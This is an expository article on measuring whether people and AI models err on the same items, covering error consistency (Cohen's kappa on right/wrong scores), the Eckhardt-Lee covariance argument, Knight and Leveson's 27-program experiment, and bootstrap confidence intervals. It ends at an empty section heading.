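# Measuring whether people and AI models make mistakes on the same items

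## Why accuracy does not show whether two checkers fail together

Error overlap is the extent to which two decision makers get the same cases wrong. They may be a person and an AI model, two people, two models or two computer programs. Overlap matters when one checks the other's work, as when a radiologist reads a scan that software has also read, or an employee reviews answers that a language model drafted. The second check removes an error only if the checker does not get the same case wrong. In the 1980s, software engineers studied how far separately written programs could compensate for each other's errors. Vision researchers later developed measures of overlap to compare people with image-recognition networks, and medical researchers have since applied the idea to clinicians and language models.

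Accuracy, the share of cases a party gets right, is a poor guide to whether two parties get the same cases wrong. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) point out that two systems can reach similar accuracy with very different strategies, so comparing the strategies requires looking at which inputs each system gets wrong. Their measure, error consistency, applies Cohen's kappa (a standard index of agreement beyond chance) to right/wrong scores.

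### The four-cell table

To compare a person with a model, a researcher gives both the same items, which may be questions, images or cases. The researcher then scores each response against the item's reference answer, which is the answer the researcher treats as correct. The person should answer unaided, before seeing any of the model's output, because otherwise the record mixes the person's own errors with errors copied from the model.

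Every item then falls into one of four cells: both right, only the model wrong, only the person wrong, or both wrong. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recommend that hospitals compile this record before they adopt a language model. They point out that two models can both be 90% accurate while one fails exactly where the clinicians do and the other catches what the clinicians miss.

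Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong and a person gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, the person should fail on 20% of the items the model gets wrong, the same rate as on all items, which makes 20 shared errors. But the same totals are possible with any number of shared errors from 0 to 100.

| Items out of 1,000 | Independent errors | 80 errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
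| Only the model wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Only the person wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Person's accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Answering alone, the person correctly answers 80 of the 100 items the model gets wrong in the first case, but only 20 in the second. Anyone who saw only the accuracies would rate the two pairs as equally safe.

The shared error rate, also called the double-fault rate, is the share of all items that both parties get wrong. It is 2% in the first case and 8% in the second. The conditional miss rate is the share of the model's errors on which the person also fails, which is 20% in the first case and 80% in the second. In this example, "fails" means giving a wrong unaided answer. In a review task, the person sees the model's answer and fails by not flagging the error. That rate may be quite different, so a conditional miss rate should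 be labeled with the kind of failure it counts. It also needs the right denominator, because the 80 shared errors in the second case are 80% of the model's errors but only 40% of the person's.

Raw agreement is a poor substitute for the table. The person and the model are both right or both wrong on 740 items in the first case and 860 in the second, but the second pair also fails together more often. A hospital or company that sends disagreements to a third party would catch 80 of the model's errors with the first pair and 20 with the second.

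The less accurate of two models can even be the better partner. A model that gets 150 items wrong, independently of the person, leaves 30 items on which both fail, against 80 for the 90% accurate model in the right-hand column. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, make this argument about software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. A program that was especially good at the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, they write, even if it did much worse on most other cancers. (Its extra errors would still cost something, since somebody has to resolve the disagreements.)

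### Why multiplying error rates goes wrong

The figure of 20 came from multiplying 10% by 20%. The rule that holds without any assumption is slightly different:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(person fails, given that the model failed)

The second factor is the conditional miss rate. The person's overall error rate of 20% can replace it only if knowing that the model failed on an item gives no information about whether the person failed on it. Statisticians call this independence, and it is a much stronger condition than working separately. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that the engineering literature uses the word loosely. Teams that never talk to each other are "independent" in the everyday sense, but their programs may still fail together.

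Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why two checkers generally fail together. They studied programs, but their derivation also applies to a model and a person. For each item x, let a(x) be the probability that the model gets it wrong and b(x) the probability that the person does. One can think of b(x) as the share of people in a given group, such as third-year residents, who would get that item wrong.

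The first step is to hold the item fixed. The two parties do not communicate, so on this one item nothing connects their failures except the item itself, and the probability that both fail is a(x) × b(x). The second step is to average this product over all the items. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Hence:

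P(both fail) = mean of a(x) × mean of b(x) + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

Multiplying error rates gives the first term and leaves out the second.

In a small example, 800 of the same 1,000 items are easy and 200 are hard. The model fails on 5% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones, for 40 + 60 = 100 errors. The person fails on 10% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, for 80 + 120 = 200 errors. Within each group, their failures are independent. The expected number of shared errors is therefore 800 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 4 on the easy items and 200 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 36 on the hard ones, or 40 in total. That is twice the 20 expected from the overall error rates (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20), even though the model and the person had no contact. The whole difference comes from the covariance of 0.02, or 20 items in 1,000.

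The extra term is zero if either party finds all items equally hard. If the person had failed on 20% of both the easy and the hard items, the expected overlap would be 20 again. The extra term can also be negative. If the person fails on only 4% of the items that are hard for the model and 24% of the rest, they still make 200 errors, but the expected overlap drops to 12.

Eckhardt and Lee considered versions drawn from a single population of programmers, so a(x) and b(x) are the same function. The covariance then becomes a variance, which cannot be negative, and independence holds only if difficulty is constant across practically all inputs. They thought this unlikely in most applications. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods and found that these could in theory fail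 together less often than if they failed independently. A person and a model fit this second description better, since what is hard for one need not be hard for the other. Strigini and colleagues write out the equation for a human reader and a machine, and interpret a negative covariance as useful diversity, a form of complementarity in which one tends to be right where the other is wrong.

Checkers with low error rates can still fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee stress that the departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, and it can vary a lot even when the average is low. In one of their illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A single program then fails about twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent,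 having five such programs vote would reduce the failure probability by more than five orders of magnitude, but in the model with varying difficulty the reduction is about two. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion would take seventeen programs, compared with five under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty is actually distributed and chose these numbers as plausible ones, so the illustration shows how misleading the independence assumption can be but doesn't measure its effect in any actual system.

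Adding more checkers does not always help either, because a majority vote reduces errors only on items that most checkers would get right. If 60% of checkers would get an item wrong, a majority vote of three gets it wrong about 65% of the time, and larger panels get it wrong even more often.

The equation describes averages over parties of a given kind, so a particular team's reviewer may overlap with the model more or less than reviewers in general do. Similarly, two particular programs may never fail on the same input even though they come from a population in which failures are independent on average. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a coin twice and getting two heads, which does not show that the coin is biased.

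### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of the independence assumption concerned N-version programming, a method in which several teams write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority output. Its promised reliability rests on the teams making different mistakes. (The method is attracting experimenters again now that language models write programs cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).)

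Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students write 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program took simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program already tested on several million cases. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

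The programs were very accurate. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% level.

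The counts for individual pairs are more striking than the total. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Program 22, also from Irvine, failed most often of the whole set, on 9,656 inputs, but shared only 36 of program 8's failures. Program 20 was right 99.9% of the time, yet it would have been no help to a user who wanted a second program to catch program 8's errors. Program 22 failed about ten times as often as program 20 but was right on 287 of the 323 inputs where program 8 failed.

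The result angered some of the method's proponents. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the programmers were students who followed a casual development process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the problem was too small to allow diverse programs. They argued that stricter rules would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. In their own study, six teams produced programs with 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

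Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They said the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 compared well with the 0.27 reported by one of the UCLA experiments (though they concede that this experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs). They also said the 64-page specification in the UCLA study prescribed algorithms and so restricted diversity more than their own short one did. Their most important answer was that the critics had counted identical faults in the code, whereas a voting system breaks down when programs fail on the same input, for whatever reason. As far as they could find, nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence. A NASA-led team that included Kelly did test 20 other programs for it,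 and by Knight and Leveson's account reached the same conclusion they had.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question, even allowing for its being written by one side of the dispute. The critics offered no data of their own on coincident failures to counter the 1,255 reported. They could still be right that a more disciplined process would reduce the overlap, but testing that required a controlled comparison, and nobody had run one by the time of the reply. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this particular problem, and left open whether the result would extend to other programs.

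Using more than one program still helped in their experiment. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for three programs with a majority vote, an improvement of seventeen or eighteen times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual rates would have given roughly one failure in a million, an improvement of several hundred times. Littlewood and colleagues, reviewing the field fifteen years after the experiment, similarly concluded that diversity can be expected to bring some gain in reliability, that people disagree about how much, and that the assumption of independence is not tenable. Likewise, a person's check on a model is probably worth something, but the accuracies alone do not show how much.

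### Shared difficulty and shared cause

Knight and Leveson suggest two distinct explanations for why programs written by people who had never met failed on the same inputs. One is that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so anyone is more likely to make mistakes there. When the researchers asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. The other explanation is that the programmers may have brought the same misconception to the task.

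Shared difficulty comes from the item itself. A blurred image, an ambiguous question or a case with missing information makes almost everyone more likely to fail, including checkers with nothing else in common. Amoei and colleagues give the example of screening mammography, where lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI.

A person and a model can make the same mistake because they learned from the same material. A language model trains largely on text that people wrote, and Amoei and colleagues note that it may absorb from medical writing the habits of thought that mislead clinicians. Suppose textbooks repeated an outdated dosage rule for years. A model trained on them and a doctor who studied from them may both confidently apply the rule to a case that looks routine. Someone who had never heard of the rule might look up the dose and get it right.

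Two checkers can fail on the same item because it is hard or because it triggers a false belief. Both causes raise the probability of failing on that item and push the covariance up, so the equation above does not distinguish between them. The four-cell table does not either, because it records only whether each checker was right or wrong.

The faults in the 27 programs also show that a shared cause and overlapping failures can be only loosely connected. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but false at the limited precision the programs used. This misconception caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between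 them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This omission made one program fail 231 times and a second fail 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. Other coincident failures had no apparent common misconception behind them. In their reply, Knight and Leveson describe faults in entirely unrelated parts of different programs that still produced failures on the same inputs. We therefore cannot infer from a shared false belief that two parties fail together, or the reverse.

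Whether shared errors come from hard items or from a shared misconception matters mostly for deciding what to do about the overlap. Reviewers can often see that an item is hard. If a scan is blurred, a reviewer can slow down, ask for a better one or pass the case on, but swapping in another reviewer of the same skill will not help much. With a shared misconception, the item shows no sign of a problem, so extra care from the same reviewer is unlikely to help, but a reviewer with different training might catch the error at once.

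In a later experiment with eight programs, which Knight and Leveson cite in their reply, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to uncover the faults that cause correlated failures. Knight and Leveson's explanation is that if programmers commonly make an error, the people who construct the test data are likely to make it too.

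## How error consistency is calculated and what its values mean

Error consistency compares how often two parties agree with how often they would agree based on their accuracies alone, which puts pairs with different accuracies on one scale. For example, suppose two parties share 80 errors on 1,000 items. That is a lot if they make 100 and 200 errors, since independent errors would coincide on about 20 items, but few if they make 400 errors each, since independent errors would then coincide on about 160.

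Comparing decision makers item by item is an idea from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli give rise to perception. In a 1964 article on hearing, David Green argued that researchers should try to predict a person's response to each individual stimulus, not just average performance over many stimuli and many people. This approach became known as "molecular psychophysics." According to Geirhos and colleagues, Green also predicted that accuracy would stop being a good way to assess models of perception once the models became more advanced.

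The formula is that of kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters who sort the same cases into categories, such as two doctors who each assign a diagnosis. Raw agreement is misleading there too. In a teaching example from *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, one observer answers "No" to everything and appears to agree with a colleague because the colleague often answers "No." Another observer agrees with that colleague on 68% of the subjects, exactly the rate expected if their ratings were unrelated. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the many extensions proposed since Cohen's paper.

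Geirhos and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2020. Their measure compares right/wrong scores, not the answers themselves. The formula therefore doesn't include the number of answer options, and two parties who give different wrong answers to an item count as agreeing on it.

### The calculation

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items on which both parties are right or both are wrong. The chance agreement, c_exp, is the value c_obs should have if their errors were independent. With accuracies p1 and p2, both are right by chance on p1·p2 of the items and both wrong on (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so

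c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Error consistency is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In the running example, the model is right on 90% of 1,000 items and the person on 80%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With 20 shared errors, the observed agreement is also 0.74, so κ is 0. With 80 shared errors, the observed agreement is 0.86, so κ is 0.12 / 0.26, or about 0.46.

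| Shared errors | c_obs | κ | Share of the model's errors that the person also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 40% |
| 80 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 100% |

The row with 40 shared errors is the earlier case of easy and hard items.

Once the accuracies are fixed, κ depends only on the number of shared errors. In this example it equals (shared errors − 20) / 130, so each additional shared error raises it by about 0.008. This is why the name "error consistency" makes sense, even though the formula also counts the items that both parties get right.

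### Bounds from unequal accuracies

In the last row of the table, the person fails on every item the model gets wrong and would be useless as a check, yet κ is only 0.62. The person makes 200 errors and the model makes 100, so at least 100 of the person's errors fall on items the model gets right, and these count as disagreements. In general, c_obs cannot exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies, so κ can reach 1 only if the accuracies are equal.

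The limit on κ gets much lower as the accuracies move apart. If a person is right on 80% of the items and a model on 20%, κ cannot exceed 0.12, even if the model also makes every error the person makes. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) therefore warn against taking κ at face value in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Without knowing the accuracies, a reader cannot tell whether κ is low because the errors fall on different items or because one party makes many more of them.

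κ can reach −1 only if both parties are right exactly half the time and never on the same item. Klein and colleagues write that equal accuracies make every value from −1 to 1 possible, but equal accuracies only guarantee that κ can reach 1. For two parties who are each 90% accurate, the minimum is −0.11, which occurs when they never fail on the same item. In the running example the minimum is −0.15, which is close to zero but means that the person correctly answers every item the model gets wrong.

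Geirhos and colleagues give bounds that depend on c_exp alone. When c_exp is at least 0.5, these are

(√(2·c_exp − 1) − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) ≤ κ ≤ 1

For a c_exp of 0.74, the formula gives a range of −0.18 to 1. This is wider than the actual range of −0.15 to 0.62 because two parties who are each about 85% accurate also have a c_exp of 0.74, and they could agree perfectly. When both accuracies are known, it is better to compute the range directly from them.

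### The covariance form and the edge cases

κ is closely related to the covariance that made two checkers fail together more often than their error rates suggest. Let e1 and e2 be the two error rates. The observed agreement equals 1 − e1 − e2 + 2·P(both fail), and the chance agreement equals 1 − e1 − e2 + 2·e1·e2. Subtracting one from the other leaves twice the difference between P(both fail) and e1·e2. That difference is the covariance of the two parties' right/wrong scores, so

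κ = 2·Cov / (1 − c_exp)

With 80 shared errors, the covariance is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, and dividing twice that by 0.26 again gives 0.46. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) derives this covariance form and describes κ as a measure of difficulty alignment, the extent to which items that are hard for people are also hard for a model.

A slightly different version of the measure compares a model's score on each item with the share of ten people who got that item right, rather than comparing the model with one person at a time. The covariance form also works for this version and gives one value for the whole panel. For the 45 models tested, that value never differed by more than 0.013 from the average of ten separate κ values.

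The covariance form also shows why κ is 0 when one party is always right or always wrong. That party's score never varies, so its covariance with the other party's score is zero. But if both are always right, c_exp is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so κ is undefined. Klein and colleagues remark that error consistency makes no sense where there are no errors.

A reviewer who gets every item right, including those the model gets wrong, can thus have the same κ of 0 as one who gets every item wrong.

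### The same κ with different miss rates

Rearranging the covariance form gives the conditional miss rate for unaided answers. With e_m for the model's error rate and e_h for the person's, it is

P(person wrong, given that the model is wrong) = e_h + κ·(1 − c_exp) / (2·e_m)

The right-hand side includes the accuracies as well as κ, and the accuracies have a large effect. All four pairs below have a κ of 0.46.

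| Model's error rate | Person's error rate | Share of the model's errors that the person also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 80% |
| 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 52% |
| 40% | 40% | 68% |

The first two rows show the same results with the roles swapped. κ is the same whether the model checks the person or the person checks the model, but a hospital that wants a person to check a model cares only about the second case. If a study reports κ and both accuracies, readers can work out all four cells. From κ alone, they cannot tell how many of the model's errors the person would get right, let alone how many the person would notice when reviewing the model's answers.

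### The copying model

Klein and colleagues propose a more concrete interpretation of κ. In their model, one party copies the other's outcome on each item with a fixed probability, p_copy, and otherwise responds independently. If the two have the same accuracy, κ equals p_copy.

Suppose each outcome is either right or wrong, and both parties have error rate e. The second party either copies the first's error, with probability p_copy, or makes one by chance, so both are wrong with probability e × [p_copy + (1 − p_copy)·e]. Subtracting e² gives a covariance of p_copy·e·(1 − e). Error consistency is twice this covariance divided by 1 − c_exp. For equal accuracies, 1 − c_exp is 2·e·(1 − e), so error consistency equals p_copy.

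With unequal accuracies, κ equals p_copy multiplied by a mismatch factor f. Writing s for the accuracy of the party whose outcomes the other copies, the factor is

f = (1 − s² − (1 − s)²) / (1 − c_exp)

The factor f depends on who copies whom. For the pair with 80 shared errors, if the model copies the person, s is 0.8 and f is 0.32 / 0.26 = 1.23, so a κ of 0.46 corresponds to copying on 37.5% of the items. If the person copies the model, s is 0.9 and f is 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69, so the same κ corresponds to copying on about 67% of the items.

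The four-cell table also gives these figures directly. The person is wrong on 80% of the items the model gets wrong and on 13.3% of the items it gets right. The difference, 66.7 percentage points, is the copying probability for a person who copies the model. In the other direction, the model is wrong on 40% of the items the person gets wrong and on 2.5% of the rest, a difference of 37.5 points. The first figure is the relevant one for someone who wants a person to check a model, because it measures how much the person's risk of error rises when the model is wrong.

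In the model, the second party copies only whether the first was right or wrong, so its wrong answer may be a different one. The word "copying" isn't literal, because in a real test the second party could not know whether the first was right. A positive κ also doesn't show that one party influenced the other. In the example with easy and hard items, κ was 0.15 even though the parties had no contact. The model cannot represent negative values, because it treats κ as the probability of copying, and a probability cannot be below zero.

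Because of the mismatch factor f, a more accurate model can have a higher κ even if it copies the person no more often. Suppose the person is right on 80% of the items and the model always copies 37.5% of the person's outcomes. κ is then 0.32 if the model's overall accuracy is 70%, 0.375 if it is 80%, and 0.46 if it is 90%. If the person were wrong more than half the time, κ would instead fall as the model's accuracy rose. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items on which people are right exactly half the time, because f is then 1 and κ equals p_copy for a model of any accuracy. This suits laboratory experiments in which the researcher can blur or distort the images, but it is less practical for comparing models with radiologists on ordinary scans.

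### Kappa's paradoxes and the alternatives

Kappa has had critics for decades, mainly because its value depends on how often raters use each category. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, reports that several authors wanted researchers to check how common a condition was before comparing studies. In error consistency, the two categories are "right" and "wrong," so the criticism is that kappa depends on the error rates.

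Warrens (2014), in *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa*, gives exact versions of the so-called paradoxes of κ. In his examples, every pair of raters agrees on 80% of the cases. If we read his categories as right and wrong, κ is 0.38 when both raters are right 80% of the time and 0.58 when both are right 60% of the time. It is highest, at 0.62, when their accuracies differ, with one right 60% of the time and the other 40%.

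κ differs between these pairs because c_exp differs. Two parties who are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of the items by chance, so 80% agreement is not much of an improvement. For accuracies of 60% and 40%, chance agreement is only 48%. Warrens cites the statistician Werner Vach's reply to critics that kappa's dependence on these rates follows from its purpose, which is to adjust for chance agreement. This seems right for error overlap. Both pairs agree on 80% of the items, but the first pair shares errors on 10% of them and the 60% and 40% pair on 40%. κ partly reflects this large difference, which is missing from raw agreement.

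A more serious problem arises when errors are rare. Athreya and Malladi note that two independent parties with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of items by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. At 99% accuracy, each party makes only 10 errors in 1,000 items, and they agree on at least 980. κ is −0.01 if they share no errors, 0.09 if they share one and 0.19 if they share two. A single item can change the conclusion, so such values are hard to interpret without confidence intervals.

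κ also depends on the mix of items. Suppose a researcher adds 1,000 easy items, which the person and the model both get right, to the original 1,000 with 20 shared errors. κ rises from 0 to 0.07, and it would reach 0.12 if the researcher added 9,000 easy items instead. In both cases, the person still gets wrong 20% of the items the model gets wrong. The higher values are correct, because the errors are concentrated in one part of the larger test, but κ values from tests with different shares of easy items are not directly comparable.

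*The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic* (Julious and Flight, 2014) recommends looking at other statistics alongside kappa, including raw agreement, the maximum attainable kappa and a version adjusted for prevalence and bias. The adjusted version replaces c_exp with 0.5 and so equals 2·c_obs − 1. It is of little use for studying error overlap because it no longer corrects for accuracy. In the running example, the pair with independent errors would score 0.48 rather than 0.

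Dividing κ by its maximum is more informative. With 80 shared errors, this gives 0.46 / 0.62 = 0.75, so the overlap is three quarters of the way from chance to the most that the accuracies allow. Klein and colleagues mention a 2020 proposal by Veli Safak to scale κ between its theoretical limits to separate it from accuracy. But the rescaled value doesn't give the miss rate either. If the person makes 100 errors, the model makes 200, and all of the person's errors are among the model's, the rescaled κ is 1, but the person correctly answers half the items the model gets wrong. The ratio also becomes unstable when the maximum is small. For accuracies of 80% and 20% on 1,000 items, one extra shared error adds 0.003 to κ and 0.025 to the rescaled value.

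The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of right/wrong scores:

φ = Cov / √(p1·(1 − p1)·p2·(1 − p2))

In the example, φ is 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.50, compared with a κ of 0.46. Apart from a factor of 2, φ and κ have the same numerator, so they always have the same sign. They are equal when the accuracies are equal, and otherwise φ is further from zero. The maximum φ in the example is 0.67, so unequal accuracies affect φ too.

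Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out because earlier work had found it unsuitable for measuring agreement. That objection is strong for numerical ratings, where two raters correlate perfectly even if one always gives twice the other's score. It is weaker for right/wrong scores, because their correlation, φ, reaches 1 only if the two parties fail on exactly the same items. Using φ instead of κ would rarely change a conclusion, but the two shouldn't be mixed in one comparison.

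### From shared errors to a shared strategy

Geirhos and colleagues argue that making similar errors is a "necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for using similar strategies. To show why it isn't sufficient, they give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which use different methods but always produce the same output. Comparing only the outputs would show perfect agreement and wouldn't reveal that the methods differ.

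If the sample is large enough to rule out luck, a positive κ shows that something connects the two parties' errors. That may only be the difficulty of the items or the order in which people saw them. Geirhos and colleagues note that people may make more errors toward the end of an experiment because they are tired. Two tired people who see the images in the same order will tend to fail on the same ones, so each participant should get a different random order. Geirhos and colleagues also describe κ > 0 as "similar strategies" at one point, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports.

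If two systems each respond to an item in the same way every time, and both use the same strategy, they must make the same errors on the same input. But people guess, lose concentration and sometimes press the wrong key, so two people with the same strategy may fail on different items.

How much this matters depends on how far the item determines the outcome. If two people have the same probability a(x) of failing on each item x, their covariance is the variance of a(x), as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and

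expected κ = variance of a(x) / (ā·(1 − ā))

where ā is the average error rate. If every item is either certain to defeat them or certain not to, κ is 1. If they fail on every item with the same probability of 20%, the expected κ is 0, although they are identical in every respect. The person in the example with easy and hard items, who failed on 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, falls between these extremes. The variance is 0.04 and ā·(1 − ā) is 0.16, so two such people would have an expected κ of only 0.25. The same figure would apply to one person who took the test twice and remembered nothing of the first attempt.

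Geirhos and colleagues write that zero error consistency implies different strategies. This inference fails if one party makes no errors, because κ is then zero by definition. It also requires evidence that each party responds consistently when presented with the same item again. Nixon and Bell (1971) collected such evidence in *Reliability of Ratings in an Auditory Signal‐Detection Experiment*, in which four listeners rated the same 100 sound samples on ten occasions. Half of the samples contained a tone in noise and half contained only noise, and the ratings were more reliable for the samples with the tone. How much a person's responses vary can therefore depend on the type of item, and a researcher can measure this variation only by presenting items more than once.

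Most comparisons of people and models use a different reference value, the human–human ceiling, which is the average κ between people. In the data that Athreya and Malladi used, ten people identified objects from their silhouettes. The average κ over the 45 pairs was 0.49, but individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Some of this spread must be due to chance, since there were only 80 images. A κ of 0.15 is not enough to conclude that two people, or a person and a model, recognize objects by different methods.

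The ceiling is not a strict maximum either. A model that always failed on the 200 hard items in the earlier example and never on the others would have an expected κ of 0.50 with the person described above. That is twice the expected κ for two people who share that person's strategy exactly, because only the person's responses are noisy in the comparison with the model.

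## How many items are needed and what distorts the result

In the running example, a person and a model share 80 errors on 1,000 items, and κ is 0.46. On another 1,000 items of the same kind, they might have shared 65 errors or 95. For years, researchers reported error consistency without estimates of how much it could vary from one sample of items to another. Klein and colleagues provide a confidence interval and a significance test, and use them to recheck published results.

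### The bootstrap interval and the significance test

The confidence interval for κ comes from bootstrapping, a method that treats the collected data as a stand-in for the population they came from. The researcher draws N items at random from the original N, putting each one back after it is drawn, so some appear several times and others not at all. The person's and the model's right/wrong scores for an item must stay together, because drawing them separately would break the link between the person's mistakes and the model's. The researcher calculates κ for the drawn items and repeats the process thousands of times. The range covered by the middle 95% of the resulting values is the 95% confidence interval.

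For the pair with 80 shared errors, the interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.53. With only 100 items in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.23 to 0.69.

The significance test asks how often two independent parties with similar accuracies would produce a κ at least as far from zero as the measured one:

1. From each party's counts of right and wrong answers, work out which true accuracies are plausible. Klein and colleagues use a beta distribution for this, which is wider when there are fewer items.
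2. Draw one plausible accuracy for each party.
3. Simulate N right/wrong scores for each party, independently of the other's, and calculate κ.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of simulated values that are at least as far from zero as the measured κ, in either direction.

Suppose the person makes 20 errors on 100 items, the model makes 10, and they share four. κ is 0.15, but if their errors were independent, they would still share four or more about 11% of the time, so the result could easily be luck. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, κ is still 0.15, but luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

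A significant result only means that κ probably isn't zero. A hospital choosing between two models wants to know whether one model's errors overlap less with its staff's errors than the other's do. To test this, the researcher can calculate both models' κ on every bootstrap draw and record the difference. Athreya and Malladi point out that this paired comparison is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because both models answered the same items.

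### How the interval depends on accuracy

In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found intervals about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. The intervals were wider for parties that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They note that 0.2 is roughly the difference between humans and machines in the benchmark they reanalyze.

The large-sample formula that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969 gives similar figures. For a true κ of 0.5 and two equally accurate parties, the 95% interval has these widths:

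| Accuracy of both parties | 200 items | 400 items | 1,000 items | Items needed for a width of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1,200 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1,500 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 3,200 |
| 95% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 6,100 |

Halving the width takes four times as many items.

Small samples also bias κ toward zero when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A person or model that is right 95% of the time will make no errors in 36% of samples of 20 items, and κ is then zero or undefined regardless of how much the errors truly overlap. In the simulations, these zeros pulled the estimates below the true value of 0.5.

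Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per party and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. An accuracy of 50% would give narrower intervals and make κ easier to interpret, but psychologists usually aim higher to keep participants motivated. Completing 1,000 trials is feasible when each one is a glance at a picture, but a doctor who needs five minutes per case would need more than 80 hours.

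### Two benchmarks reanalyzed

Model-vs-human, a 2021 benchmark by Robert Geirhos and others, compares 52 image-recognition networks with people on images distorted in 17 ways. Each condition has 160 to 640 images and usually four to six human observers. The benchmark averages κ over observers, then over the conditions of each distortion, then over distortions. Klein and colleagues bootstrapped this whole calculation 10,000 times.

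People are more consistent with one another than with any of the networks, and this result held up. The ranking of the networks is less certain, because each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors. The final averages are much more stable than the results for individual distortions.

The paper measured how much the ranking changes by comparing the original order with the order in each bootstrap draw, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average τ was 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs kept their order and 6% swapped. The paper mistakenly describes it as an 88% chance that a pair keeps its order. The 52 networks form 1,326 pairs, so about 80 pairs swap in a typical draw. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable at separating the top from the bottom, but not one network from the next. A paired comparison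 might settle some of the closer cases, since all the networks saw the same images.

Differences in accuracy may also explain part of the human–machine gap, and the confidence intervals don't rule this out. People are about equally accurate, while many networks do far worse than people on the distorted images, which puts a low limit on the κ between a network and a person. Klein and colleagues say we should therefore expect human pairs to score higher from the outset.

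Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they resemble the brain, uses the same human data. It doesn't store the networks' item-by-item responses, so Klein and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals directly by bootstrapping those responses. Instead, they simulated responses with their copying model, guessing each network's accuracy from the range consistent with its κ. A network trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, came first, but the data were insufficient to determine which of the other leading networks was second.

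### Which people the model is compared with

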